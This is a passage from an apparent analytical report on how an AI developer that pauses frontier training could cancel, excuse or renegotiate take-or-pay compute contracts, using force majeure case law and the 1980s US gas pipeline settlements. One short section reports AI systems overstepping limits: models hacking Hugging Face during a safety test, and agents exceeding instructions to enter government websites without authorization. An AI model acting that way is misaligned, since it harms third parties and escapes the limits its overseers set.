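Some developers can also postpone payment or delivery. Anthropic's notes to Broadcom postpone rent, with interest. In November 2025, CoreWeave told investors that a data-center developer was behind schedule, and that the affected customer had agreed to take the capacity later and extend the contract's end date. CoreWeave kept the contract's full value, so the customer could postpone its payments but not reduce them. The Wall Street Journal later reported delays at a Texas site that CoreWeave was preparing for OpenAI.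 Postponement is still useful to a pausing developer because it moves payments to months when the developer can use the machines.

### An exit calendar

The next table shows estimates of what Anthropic could avoid paying if it paused on January 1, 2027, and used every exit as soon as it could. The estimates are based on both SpaceXAI agreements ending on May 31 and a quarter of Microsoft's capacity arriving late enough to cancel. The Microsoft figures spread the minimum evenly over the contract, which probably overstates the early savings.

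| Payments avoided, $ billion | First 90 days | First year | First three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI, on notice | 0 | 22 | 74 to 93 |
| Lambda, for the missed deadline | 0 | A few at most | Part of 34.9 |
| Microsoft, for late tranches | 0.4 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Amazon and Google | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The SpaceXAI range is wide because the filing says only that the agreements extend into 2029. The lower figure assumes they would have ended in May 2029, as SpaceX's June prospectus said, and the higher figure assumes they would have run until early December. The table assumes no serious breach of the Amazon and Google contracts. Published accounts of the Google contract describe a true-up but no right to cancel.

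The amount Anthropic reports as due in the 12 months after September 2026 probably already excludes the $22 billion. Only about $19.7 billion of it appears to be for SpaceXAI, while staying for all 12 months would cost more than $31 billion. The company seems to have counted fees only up to the first date on which it could leave. If so, leaving would reduce Anthropic's planned spending but not the amount it reports as due, and subtracting the $22 billion from that amount would greatly understate what a pause would cost.

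Late delivery saves little in the first year because few of the conditional payments fall due by then. Canceling the later payments would mostly mean losing machines due to arrive after a short pause, when the developer would want them.

### Rejoining the queue

A notice period can outlast a short pause. If a developer gives 90 days' notice on the first day of a six-week pause, it pays for the machines throughout the pause and then loses them seven weeks after training resumes.

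Even after a longer pause, it has to replace what it gave up. Anthropic orders long-term capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a returning developer may have to rent at short-term prices while it waits. If the machines would otherwise have stood idle, the exit pays for itself once the pause reaches this length:

break-even pause = notice period + price premium × months of expensive replacement

The price premium is the extra cost of the replacement as a share of the old price. With 90 days' notice and 12 months of replacement, the results are:

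| Replacement costs this much more | Break-even pause |
|---|---|
| 25% | 6 months |
| 50% | 9 months |
| 100% | 15 months |
| 200% | 27 months |

The last two rows match Palihapitiya's prediction of prices at two to three times the current level. He was describing a severe shortage, so those rows are pessimistic, but financing costs also suggest higher prices for new capacity. Patience reports that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yield around 15%, and a supplier that borrows at such rates has to charge more. Parekh puts the gain from opening Anthropic's new capacity a month early at $1.3 billion, a rough guide to what a month's wait could also cost a developer of that size.

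Suppose $12 billion of the example developer's $70 billion is under contracts it can end on 90 days' notice. If it gives notice at the start of a one-year pause, it pays $3 billion during the notice period and saves $9 billion. If it then pays 50% more for replacement machines for 12 months, the extra cost is $6 billion, which leaves a net saving of $3 billion. With a six-month pause, it would have a net loss of $3 billion.

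Whether the developer should leave depends on what it could get by reselling. Leaving would save it $9 billion of the $20 billion it has committed to unwanted capacity, with the other $11 billion left to resell. In the glut described earlier, it would recover $2.2 billion from resale, for a total of $11.2 billion, compared with $4 billion if it stayed and resold everything. Replacement machines would also be cheap if the glut lasted. In a tight market, leaving would raise the total only from $18 billion to $18.9 billion, and replacing the machines could easily cost more than the difference. The developer would then do better to keep the contract and sublease the machines, which would also let it choose who uses them during the pause.

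## Force majeure, legal excuse and government orders

If a contract doesn't let the developer exit, the developer can still argue that it is legally excused from paying. The three main grounds in US law are a force majeure clause, impracticability and frustration of purpose. Courts can apply the last two even when the contract doesn't mention them.

### What each excuse requires

A party that relies on a force majeure clause must usually show that the clause covers the event, that the event was outside the party's control and prevented it from performing, and that it gave prompt notice. The exact wording matters greatly. For example, one coal buyer's clause covered "any cause beyond [its] reasonable control", including government orders that wholly or partly prevented the buyer from using the coal.

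Section 261 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of US contract law that courts often follow, covers impracticability. It excuses a party from performing if an event makes performance impracticable, the party was not at fault, and both sides had assumed when they signed that the event would not happen. Performance doesn't have to be impossible, but a higher cost is rarely enough. The party is also not excused if the contract assigned it the risk.

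The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that the states have adopted with variations, has a similar rule for sales of goods in section 2-615. It protects a seller that obeys a government order in good faith, even if the order later proves invalid. The text mentions only sellers. An official comment extends the rule to some buyers, and many courts have followed that comment. But Judge Posner (1986) notes in *Northern Indiana Public Service Co. v. Carbon County Coal Co.* that Indiana never adopted it.

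A buyer's main duty is to pay, and Posner explains that events rarely make paying impracticable. Frustration of purpose, in section 265 of the Restatement, covers a buyer that can still pay but would get nothing of value for its money. In the leading case, *Krell v. Henry* (1903), Henry rented rooms in London to watch the coronation of Edward VII. The coronation was postponed because the king had appendicitis, and the court excused Henry from paying the rest of the rent.

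Of the three excuses, frustration comes closest to a pausing developer's situation, because the supplier's machines still work and the developer can still pay. But a developer that can serve customers on the machines or rent them out still gets much of their value. And if the obstacle is temporary, as a pause is meant to be, the law normally suspends the duty only until the obstacle ends.

### Which rules cover compute contracts

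A cloud contract looks much more like a contract for services than a sale of goods, because the customer never owns the machines. When a contract combines the two, courts in most states ask which part predominates. Section 2-615 therefore probably doesn't apply directly to most cloud contracts, and a court would use the general rules that the Restatement summarizes. This makes little difference to a developer's chances of being excused, because Posner found that the essential elements of the excuses are the same under both sets of rules.

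Chip leases fall under a separate part of the UCC, which covers leases of goods and has a strict rule for finance leases. In a finance lease, a financier buys equipment that the customer wants and leases it to that customer. Once a business customer accepts the equipment, its promise to pay becomes irrevocable. Anthropic's TPU lease, in which a new company borrowed money to buy the racks, has this general structure. If a court classed it as a finance lease, even a government order to stop training would probably not excuse Anthropic from paying the rent.

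Standard cloud terms also tend to require customers to keep paying during a force majeure event. The force majeure clauses in recent versions of AWS's and Microsoft's standard customer agreements do not excuse customers from paying. Google's general cloud terms don't expressly exclude payment from force majeure relief, so a customer has a slightly stronger argument that payment is excused. A large developer's negotiated contract may treat payment differently.

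### A utility that had to pay for coal it didn't want

In 1978 the electric utility Northern Indiana Public Service Company (NIPSCO) agreed to buy about 1.5 million tons of coal a year for 20 years from Carbon County Coal. The price started at $24 a ton, which was also the minimum, and had reached $44 by 1985. By then NIPSCO could buy electricity from other utilities for less than it cost to generate it from the coal, and Indiana's utility regulator had told it to do so wherever possible. NIPSCO stopped accepting the coal and asked a court to excuse it from the contract.

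A jury awarded Carbon County $181 million, and the appeals court upheld the award. Posner wrote that the regulator had only stopped NIPSCO from passing the extra cost on to its customers, and had not prevented it from using the coal. NIPSCO had accepted the risk of falling prices when it signed a fixed-price contract, and a force majeure clause does not protect a buyer from the normal risks of its contract. NIPSCO's frustration and impracticability defenses failed for the same reason, even though an act of government had made the contract a worse bargain.

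A developer that signs a take-or-pay contract similarly accepts the risk that it will need less compute than it promised to buy. If a new law made training less profitable, for example by requiring expensive safety tests, the developer would be in much the same position as NIPSCO.

Posner also wrote that an order to shut one of NIPSCO's plants as dangerous or polluting would have been "a true case of force majeure". A developer under a government order to stop training for safety reasons would quote this remark, but it does not bind later courts, because Posner didn't need it to decide the case. NIPSCO's clause also specifically covered orders that prevented the company from using the coal, and many compute contracts may have no similar provision.

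### A mining company that an environmental rule excused

The mining company International Minerals and Chemical Corporation (IMC) did better in *International Minerals and Chemical Corporation v. Llano, Incorporated* (Judge Barrett, 1985). IMC processed potash, which is used in fertilizer, at a plant in New Mexico. Its contract with the gas supplier Llano required it to take a minimum amount of gas each year or pay for the shortfall. About 60% of IMC's gas went to nine evaporators that released large amounts of fine particles into the air.

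In December 1978 New Mexico limited those emissions. IMC looked at scrubbers and filters, experimented with solar evaporation for about a year, and then found a chemical process that didn't need the evaporators. IMC shut down the evaporators and took less than its minimum amount of gas for the last 18 months of the contract. The trial court ordered IMC to pay $3.4 million for gas it had not taken, although Llano had sold that gas elsewhere at a higher price.

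The appeals court reversed the decision on grounds other than the force majeure clause. Barrett held that the clause didn't help IMC. Its notice was inadequate because it had telephoned Llano to warn that it would use less gas but had not explained why. The emissions rule also did not prevent IMC from paying for the gas, even if it prevented IMC from taking it.

IMC won because a separate clause reduced the minimum bill if the buyer was "unable to receive gas" for reasons beyond its reasonable control. Barrett read "unable" to mean that taking the gas was impracticable. Under Llano's strict reading, he pointed out, the word would never apply, because IMC could always have taken the gas and vented it into the air. Since IMC had no technically suitable way to keep the evaporators running and obey the rule, it owed nothing for the gas it didn't take.

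An ordinary force majeure clause might excuse a pausing developer only from using the machines, which a take-or-pay contract doesn't require anyway. The developer would therefore want a clause that reduces its minimum payment. Even with that clause, it could have more trouble than IMC did in showing that it was "unable" to use what it had bought. IMC could no longer run the equipment that used its gas, while a developer can switch many of its accelerators from training to serving customers.

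### Paying as another way of performing

Barrett's reasoning about payment follows from a general rule. If a contract lets a party perform in either of two ways and one becomes impracticable, the party must still perform the other. *Approaching the Day of Judgment*, a paper on take-or-pay litigation, classifies take-or-pay gas sales as contracts of this kind.

A take-or-pay buyer that pays without taking has not broken its contract, so many courts hold that its payment can't be a penalty. Courts refuse to enforce penalties, which are agreed payments for breaking a contract that are far out of proportion to the other side's loss. Because the buyer has not broken the contract, the seller also has no duty to limit its loss by finding another customer.

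The difference can be large. Carbon County's $181 million was its lost profit, the contract price minus the cost of mining the coal. That was less than a fifth of the roughly $1 billion that NIPSCO would have owed over the life of the contract. The trial court in Llano's case, by contrast, awarded the full price of the gas and subtracted nothing for its resale.

Suppose the example developer refuses to pay for its $20 billion of unused capacity. If its suppliers can collect the full take-or-pay amount, it owes $20 billion. If a court instead awarded damages and subtracted what the suppliers earned from new tenants, the developer would owe about $2 billion in the tight market described earlier and $16 billion in the glut. The suppliers' savings on electricity would reduce the amount slightly. But a supplier with other empty machines could argue that it would have served the new tenants on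 those machines anyway, so their rent should not be subtracted.

Some courts have been more skeptical of minimum payments. In *Lake River v. Carborundum* (1985), the appeals court that later ruled against NIPSCO considered a contract for bagging an abrasive powder. Carborundum had promised to send at least 22,500 tons over three years and to pay the going rate for any shortfall, much like a true-up in a cloud contract. The court held that the payment was a penalty because Lake River would have collected the full price of bagging the missing powder while saving the cost of the work.

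Under the Restatement, courts should likewise check whether a supposed choice between two ways of performing is in substance a disguised penalty. IMC argued that its minimum bill was a penalty, but the appeals court did not need to decide that. In *Universal Resources v. Panhandle Eastern* (1987), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court whose area includes Texas, rejected the penalty argument for a gas contract. On rehearing, it stressed that it had decided only the issues in that case and that other take-or-pay buyers might have other defenses.

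A developer would have trouble using *Lake River* against a compute supplier. Most of the supplier's costs are for chips and buildings, which it has to pay for even when the machines are off, so the contracted payment is fairly close to its real loss. The penalty argument is much stronger if the supplier has rented the same machines to someone else and kept both payments. It is weaker if the developer has a make-up right, because the developer then gets something for its money.

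### Four reasons for a pause

The table compares four reasons a developer might give its supplier. It assumes a take-or-pay contract with an ordinary force majeure clause.

| Reason | Recent example | Outside the developer's control? | Does it excuse payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary decision | Anthropic, November 2026 | No | No |
| The developer's own safety policy | OpenAI, August 2026 | No | Almost certainly not |
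| Serious incident | OpenAI, September 2026 | Rarely | Very unlikely |
| Order from a government or court | None yet | Usually | Only if the clause covers payment |

A developer that pauses voluntarily can't plausibly claim that the decision was beyond its control. Amodei made the claim even harder for Anthropic by writing that no incident had prompted its delay. The parties can agree in advance to excuse such a decision, as IMC and Llano did by listing the permanent closing of IMC's plant, with six months' notice, in their force majeure clause. A court won't add such a term for a buyer that failed to negotiate one.

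An agreement with other developers to pause would still be voluntary and could create new legal problems. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) relays a CBS News report of a lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

**A pause under the developer's own policy.** OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons why the company slowed its training in August 2026. The first was that its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test in July. The second was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its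 newest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold after that.

A supplier would answer that OpenAI wrote the policy and can change it. OpenAI's best reply might be SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the framework required a pause, pausing would also be a legal duty. But the developer still chose the framework's terms, and the law lets it revise them.

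OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September, after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, entered government websites without authorization. The company said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

Force majeure clauses often list fires and explosions, and a developer could argue that a dangerous model is comparable. But if the developer's own system caused the harm, a court would probably find that the developer was responsible for preventing it. The developer would have a better case if a foreign government had stolen its model weights, though it would still have to explain why the theft prevented it from paying.

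The supplier would also question the developer's motives. 刘 reports that some commenters wondered whether developers would routinely cite safety to explain training runs that had gone badly, since outsiders can't easily tell a real safety pause from a bad run. In a lawsuit, the supplier could demand the developer's internal records and find out whether safety was the real reason for the pause.

A government order to halt training is the developer's best ground for being excused from payment, but the developer may still have to pay. Posner's remark about closing a dangerous plant concerned a contract to take a fixed quantity of coal. Under a take-or-pay contract, Barrett's reasoning applies, and an order to stop training does not prevent the developer from paying. The developer might also be able to use the machines for something the order allows. If the order stops only part of the developer's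 work, it can excuse at most the payments for that part.

Suppose an order stops all of the example developer's capability work for a year, and a fifth of its contracts by value have a clause like IMC's. If the $20 billion of unused capacity is spread evenly among its contracts, the clause would reduce its bill by at most $4 billion.

### Where an order might come from

Two lawsuits and one proposed law could lead to such an order. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI company from developing or deploying new AI models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits accuse the companies of breaking a California law against unfair competition by putting public health at risk and disrupting people's use of computer systems and other property. Bot Mutiny found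 no ruling as of November 13.

An injunction in this case would be a weak excuse for a developer. The court would have to find that the developer had probably acted unlawfully, and impracticability and frustration protect only a party that was not at fault. The nonprofits also quote the companies' executives on the dangers of AI, and a supplier could use those quotes to show that the developer knew a halt was possible when it signed. That argument would be especially strong for contracts signed after the lawsuits began.

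Florida is seeking a narrower order. In September its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). If OpenAI could continue training by accepting those guardrails, a supplier would say the halt was avoidable, whereas IMC won partly because it had no technically suitable alternative.

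The Florida motion also raises the question of whether a government order still excuses a developer that wants it. The motion calls itself a "rare request for an injunction where the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed it", and Uthmeier invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to join. Accepting could be expensive, because an official comment to the UCC, which Barrett quotes, denies the excuse to a party that "causes or colludes in inducing the governmental action" that prevents its performance.

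OpenAI did not accept, replying that it wants policies for the entire industry, "not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). But it had already paused its most advanced training the week before the motion. If the court granted the order, a supplier could argue that OpenAI had stopped for its own reasons and that the order changed nothing.

A law would give a developer a stronger excuse than either lawsuit because it could stop training without a finding that the developer had done anything wrong. Amodei proposes letting the government block the training, internal use and release of frontier models that present "an unacceptable risk to the public". Lifland supports this power but expects disputes over the government's decisions because the science of assessing risk is so immature. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress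 to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

Anthropic probably wouldn't lose its excuse by campaigning for such a law. IMC helped write the emissions rule, helped add alternative ways to comply, and stopped using its evaporators well before the final deadline. Llano argued that IMC had complied too early. Barrett replied that the law should encourage companies to cooperate with regulators, and that IMC's conduct was not improper collusion. A developer that privately asked an agency to block its own next training run would be in a much weaker position.

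Barrett's opinion also suggests that the government might not need to issue a formal order. He cites a case in which a court excused the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas for late deliveries to Eastern Air Lines because the manufacturer had voluntarily complied with government requests to prioritize military equipment for the Vietnam War. A developer that paused at the government's request could make a similar argument, but the court excused a seller's late deliveries, and the developer would be a buyer that wanted to stop paying.

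### Why winning may come too late

NIPSCO sued in April 1985. Two months later, the trial judge ordered it to keep accepting coal, and that order lasted until the final judgment in the autumn. The appeals court ruled in August 1986, almost 16 months after NIPSCO sued. IMC waited longer, until more than three years after its contract had ended.

A one-year pause could therefore be over before a court decided whether the developer had to pay for it. If the developer stopped paying during the case and then lost, it would owe the full amount, probably with interest. The supplier might also cut off the machines that serve the developer's customers. The developer could avoid both risks by paying under protest and suing to recover the money, but it would then need enough cash to cover the whole bill during the pause. Even a developer with a good legal argument may gain more by using it to negotiate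 than by going to court.

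## Negotiating a way out: the US natural gas crisis of the 1980s

A developer that can't end its contracts and has no legal excuse can ask its suppliers to accept less than it owes. US gas pipeline companies did this in the 1980s, after signing take-or-pay contracts for expensive gas that their customers then stopped buying. By the end of 1989 they had paid gas producers about $8.6 billion to get out of roughly $44 billion of present and future obligations.

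### Why the pipelines signed

In the 1970s, interstate pipelines were mainly merchants. They bought gas from producers at the well, carried it, and resold it, mostly to the local utilities that supply homes and businesses. Federal price controls had kept prices at the well low, which discouraged drilling, and in the winter of 1976–77 parts of the country ran short of gas.

Congress responded to the shortages with the Natural Gas Policy Act of 1978, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in 1991. The act allowed higher prices for newly discovered gas. It also scheduled price controls to end in 1985 on as much as half of the domestic supply, according to *Information On Contracts Between Natural Gas Producers And Pipeline Companies*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

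Pipelines rushed to secure the new gas. *Columbia Gas System Inc*, a history of one pipeline company, describes a seller's market in which producers insisted on take-or-pay clauses. Columbia accepted them because it never wanted to face such a shortage again. Government pressure had a similar effect. In *Associated Gas Distributors v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington noted that officials berated pipeline managers for supply failures and kept predicting higher energy prices. Contracts of ten years or more were common.

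Regulation also gave pipelines little reason to buy carefully. A pipeline could pass the cost of gas on to its customers but could not mark it up, so it earned nothing extra by finding cheaper gas. It could also blend expensive new gas with old gas still under price controls, which kept the average price competitive as long as oil was expensive.

The danger seemed remote when the pipelines signed their contracts. *Gas Inventory Charges* (1990) reports that until the early 1980s, the pipelines took nearly all the gas they had agreed to buy.

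By 1982 there was more gas than customers wanted. The Justice Department's *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, Petitioner v. Associated Gas Distributors, et al* (1989), a brief to the Supreme Court, attributes the surplus to warm winters, a recession, and customers who switched to other fuels when oil prices fell.

### How the liabilities grew

The D.C. Circuit gives 75% as an example of the share of a producer's gas that a pipeline had to pay for. Suppose a producer can deliver 10 million units (thousand cubic feet) a year at $5 each. At 75%, the pipeline must pay $37.5 million a year for 7.5 million units. If its customers want only 5 million units, it pays $12.5 million a year for gas it leaves in the ground.

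The D.C. Circuit pointed out that the take-or-pay clause did little harm by itself. If the market price was $2 a unit, a pipeline that had to buy gas at $1 could easily resell it, but one that had to buy at $5 lost money whether it took the gas and resold it or left it and paid anyway.

Take-or-pay exposure is what pipelines owed, or might owe, for gas they had not taken. The table shows the amount outstanding at several dates.

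| Date | Outstanding exposure, $ billion |
|---|---|
| End of 1983 | More than 5 |
| End of 1985 | About 6.5 |
| May 1987 | 6.8 |
| March 1989 | 2.7 |
| September 1989 | 2.3 |

The 1983 figure comes from the Justice Department's brief, and the 1987 figure from *The Natural Gas Industry* (1987), by the law firm Ross, Marsh & Foster. The last two come from a pipeline association's survey, reported in *Settlements Reduce Take or Pay Exposure* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990). The sources may count exposure slightly differently.

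These balances understate how fast new claims arose, because pipelines were settling old ones at the same time. By one estimate, $7.2 billion of new exposure would build up during 1986 alone. If that was right, pipelines and producers settled about $7 billion of claims in little more than a year without reducing the balance.

### Make-up rights, market-outs, buyouts and buydowns

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate pipelines, required contracts to give buyers at least five years to collect prepaid gas under their make-up rights. But the pipeline in the example could collect prepaid gas only after taking each year's 7.5 million units. If its sales stayed at 5 million units, it would never collect any. It would prepay another $12.5 million each year, and after five years it would start losing the right to the oldest gas.

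Some contracts had a market-out clause, which let the buyer offer a lower price if it could not resell the gas at the contract price. The producer could then accept the offer or look for another buyer. With such a clause, the pipeline in the example could have cut its price to $2 and its minimum bill to $15 million. FERC suspected that most of the expensive contracts without the clause were for offshore gas and dated from before 1982.

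Pipelines without a market-out had to pay producers for relief, either through a buyout, a lump sum that canceled what the pipeline already owed, or through a buydown, a payment for better future terms. If the pipeline in the example had let two years of shortfalls build up, it would owe $25 million, and a buyout at 20 cents on the dollar would cost $5 million. A buydown that halved the price to $2.50 and lowered the required take from 75% to 50% would reduce its minimum bill from $37.5 million a year to $12.5 million.

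Pipelines usually needed both. A buyout alone would have left the contract in force, and new debt would have started to build up the next day.

### What each federal order did to the bill

Pipelines had protected themselves with minimum bills, which made local utilities pay part of a pipeline's costs, including the cost of gas, even when they bought nothing. FERC considered these bills anticompetitive, so in 1984 its Order 380 removed the cost of gas from them. Utilities could then buy less without paying for gas they didn't take. The pipelines' contracts with producers stayed the same, so pipelines now bore a risk they had previously shared with their customers.

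FERC also tried letting producers resell gas they had promised to a pipeline. The producer sold the gas at the market price, the pipeline carried it to the new buyer, and the producer credited the sale against what the pipeline owed. The equivalent for compute would be a developer handing capacity back to its provider in return for a credit. The D.C. Circuit struck down these programs in 1985 because they excluded customers who had no other source of gas, and FERC had not justified excluding them.

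Order 436, from October 1985, went much further. It offered pipelines simpler licensing if they agreed to carry anyone's gas, including gas that competed with their own. Customers could also convert their promises to buy gas into promises to pay for transport. Many could now buy cheap gas directly from producers, which left the pipelines with an even larger surplus of expensive gas.

Order 436 also weakened the pipelines' position in negotiations. Before the order, a pipeline could refuse to carry a producer's other gas unless the producer compromised on the old contract. Under the order, it had to carry that gas. FERC argued that the order was voluntary, but the court pointed out that once one pipeline accepted it, competition would force others to follow.

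In June 1987, the D.C. Circuit approved most of Order 436 in *Associated Gas Distributors* but sent it back to FERC because the agency had not dealt properly with the take-or-pay contracts. FERC had considered presuming that a settlement payment was reasonable if it stayed below a set percentage of the debt, but dropped the idea after critics warned that producers would treat the percentage as a minimum. A developer that publicly set aside $4 billion for settlements would run the same risk.

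FERC answered the court in August 1987 with Order 500, which gave pipelines back some of their bargaining power. A pipeline could refuse to carry a producer's gas unless the producer credited that gas against the pipeline's take-or-pay debt. Order 500 also let pipelines charge their customers for much of what they paid producers.

Accounts differed on how well the credits worked. The pipeline association told the Oil & Gas Journal that less than 2% of the gas carried from April to September 1989 had produced any credits. The Justice Department argued that FERC's policy as a whole had given pipelines and producers a substantial incentive to settle. Both accounts could be true, since fear of the credits could lead a producer to settle before a pipeline used them. But the cost sharing may have mattered more, because a pipeline settles more readily when its customers pay most of the cost.

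FERC never rewrote the contracts. The D.C. Circuit upheld that choice in *American Gas Association v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (1990), although an earlier panel had accused FERC of delaying its analysis until the problem went away. By 1990, the remaining exposure was indeed much smaller.

FERC's formula for dividing the costs among customers charged the most to those that had cut their purchases the most. In December 1989 the court rejected it because customers could no longer change those past decisions. FERC responded in 1990 with Order 528, which had pipelines propose new formulas. This changed which customers paid, but not how much the pipelines had paid producers.

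In 1992, Order 636 ended the pipelines' traditional business of selling gas and transport as a package. Pipelines had to shed or renegotiate their remaining supply contracts. Some could use a reverse auction, in which companies bid the payment they would need from a pipeline to take over an overpriced contract. The Energy Information Administration's *Natural Gas 1994* (1994) reports that FERC estimated the cost of this last round at $3.3 billion. FERC let pipelines pass on all reasonable costs this time because it considered these costs a direct result of regulation.

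### Who paid in the end

Under Order 500, a pipeline that carried gas for any shipper could absorb between 25% and 50% of its settlement costs and bill its customers directly for an equal amount. It could then try to recover the rest through a surcharge on all the gas it sold or carried. If it paid producers $100 million and absorbed $25 million, it could bill customers $25 million and try to recover the remaining $50 million through the surcharge. If it absorbed $50 million, it could bill customers for the other $50 million, leaving nothing to recover through a surcharge.

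The next table shows how the settlement costs were split before the costs of Order 636.

| $ billion | By the end of 1989 | By June 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Absorbed by pipelines | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Billed directly to customers | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Surcharges on gas sold or carried | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Total | 8.6 | About 10 |

Customers therefore bore almost two-thirds of the cost. Most were local utilities, which tried to pass their share on to homes and businesses, though Ross, Marsh & Foster describe state regulators as unwilling to approve such costs automatically. Factories that could easily switch to oil largely avoided paying, because a surcharge would have made them switch.

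Even a pipeline with a legal right to charge customers for its take-or-pay costs could lose those customers by doing so. The D.C. Circuit's *Public Utilities Commission of State of California v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* describes how one pipeline, Transwestern, chose to recover these costs from the customers that bought its gas and almost immediately lost the last of those customers.

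Producers gave up the most on paper, about 80 cents of each dollar, but they kept the gas. If a producer accepted $1 for a unit that a pipeline had promised to buy at $5, then sold the unit to someone else for $2, it received $3 in total, or 60% of the contract price. It lost $2, half the $4 loss that the settlement rate implies.

### Columbia's bankruptcy

Columbia Gas Transmission supplied gas that reached 8 million homes, businesses and utilities in 15 eastern states. In 1991 it was still paying up to $6.70 a unit under contracts from the 1980s, while the market price had fallen to about $1.20. The Los Angeles Times' *Columbia Gas Facing Loss of $1 Billion* reports that Columbia's parent company expected the contracts to cost it more than $1 billion and was considering offering producers up to $600 million in IOUs to renegotiate them.

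According to the Los Angeles Times' *Columbia Gas Gets Court OK to Void Costly Contracts*, Columbia offered producers 60 cents on the dollar before it went bankrupt. This was probably 60% of the amount by which the contracts exceeded the market price, since $600 million is 60% of $1 billion. If so, the offer was less generous than it seems when compared with the industry average of about 20 cents, which is a share of the full contract value.

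The offer failed, and Columbia filed for bankruptcy on July 31, 1991. James Holland, the head of the pipeline unit, said the contracts had put it in a "death spiral". High prices drove customers away, and Columbia had to spread the same obligations over fewer sales.

US bankruptcy law lets a company reject contracts that both sides still have to perform. The court let Columbia do this despite the producers' objections. Columbia no longer had to buy the gas, but the producers could claim damages alongside its other creditors.

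Columbia's bankruptcy also affected producers that had already settled. Earlier in 1991, Columbia had agreed to pay $30 million, or about 25 cents on the dollar, to a group that claimed it had underpaid them by $118 million. Oil & Gas Journal's *Columbia Seeks to Halt More Gas Purchases* reports that only half of the money had gone into escrow when Columbia filed for bankruptcy. A compute supplier that doubted a developer's finances would therefore want its settlement paid in cash on the day it signed.

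Columbia took more than four years to leave bankruptcy. Its reorganization plan set aside about $1.2 billion for producers, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Columbia Gas Files Bankruptcy Plans*. That was twice the $600 million in IOUs that the company had considered offering in 1991. For producers, waiting for the larger sum was equivalent to earning a return of about 17% a year. A separate agreement with customers ended more than 100 FERC proceedings and more than 40 court appeals, according to the same magazine's *Columbia Gas Bankruptcy Moves Forward*.

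Columbia got out of its contracts through bankruptcy, but the process was expensive. A developer would have even more to lose from bankruptcy, because its customers and researchers can leave much faster than a household can change its gas supply.

### How far the comparison with compute holds

AI developers, like the pipelines, made large commitments during a shortage and partly because of it. In both industries, a few buyers account for most of the demand. The 24 pipelines in the association's survey made 91% of US gas deliveries, and AIStockWire attributes 89% of $1.57 trillion in compute contracts to OpenAI and Anthropic.

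Sellers in such a market have a reason to keep a large buyer happy. *Resolving take-or-pay liabilities*, a discussion paper from an oil and gas producers' association, cites considerable evidence that producers and pipelines settled many disputes voluntarily. The association had an interest in saying so, because its members didn't want the government to rewrite their contracts, but the size of the settlements supports the claim.

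Compute suppliers vary much more in how badly they need the buyer. Anthropic's payments equal 39% of Akamai's revenue but only about 4% of Alphabet's. A small supplier can't afford to lose the customer, but it may be unable to accept 20 cents on the dollar because it has borrowed against the contract and its lenders expect full payment. Alphabet could easily afford that settlement but has less reason to accept it.

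Pipelines also controlled the route producers needed to reach other customers. A developer has no similar hold over Google or Amazon, which can rent the machines to someone else or use them for their own models. The developer can mainly offer future orders, prompt payment, and the early return of machines the supplier wants.

Gas that a pipeline doesn't take also stays in the ground, where the producer can sell it years later, while an unused hour of computing is lost and the chip keeps aging. Gas producers did risk losses by waiting, because they could lose their drilling leases if they stopped production, and the price of gas at the well fell 51% from 1984 to 1992 after inflation. But a compute supplier loses more from a long dispute than a gas producer did, so it has more reason to settle quickly if it has no one else to rent to.

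No regulator can make a developer's customers pay for its settlements, so if the example developer settled for $4 billion, it would bear the whole amount. If it could split the cost as the pipelines had by 1992, it would bear only about $1.4 billion. If it raised its prices to recover the $4 billion, it could lose customers, as Transwestern did.

Producers could see that pipelines were losing sales and might go bankrupt, so a settlement was often better than a claim against an insolvent company. The example developer has about $120 billion of revenue and could pay the bill, so its suppliers would have less reason to settle. A safety pause is also a choice, and a supplier would reasonably ask why it should bear the cost of a decision it had no part in. The developer could reply that it will need the machines again soon, while most pipelines could not say they would soon need $5 gas again.

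### What a pausing developer could expect

Pipelines paid an average of about 20 cents on the dollar. The Justice Department's brief gives 18.6 cents, while $8.6 billion divided by $44 billion is 19.5 cents. Either figure is easy to misuse because most of the relief was for future years, when pipelines might have taken some of the gas anyway. Only $16 billion of the $44 billion was for current liabilities. If pipelines had paid the whole $8.6 billion to settle those, the rate would have been 54 cents.

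Settlements may also have become more expensive over time. In the pipeline association's survey, the average buyout rate for April to September 1989 was 37 cents (the article prints "370", evidently a misprint). Pipelines had probably settled with the most willing producers first.

For the example developer's $20 billion of unused capacity over the next year, these rates give very different payments:

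| Basis | Cents on the dollar | Payment, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| All relief up to 1989 | 19.5 | 3.9 |
| Buyouts in mid-1989 | 37 | 7.4 |
| All payments up to 1989, counted against current liabilities only | 54 | 10.8 |

A supplier will care more about what it can earn from the machines once it has them back. The next table applies the earlier resale estimates to the supplier, assuming it could find the same tenants at the same prices as the developer.

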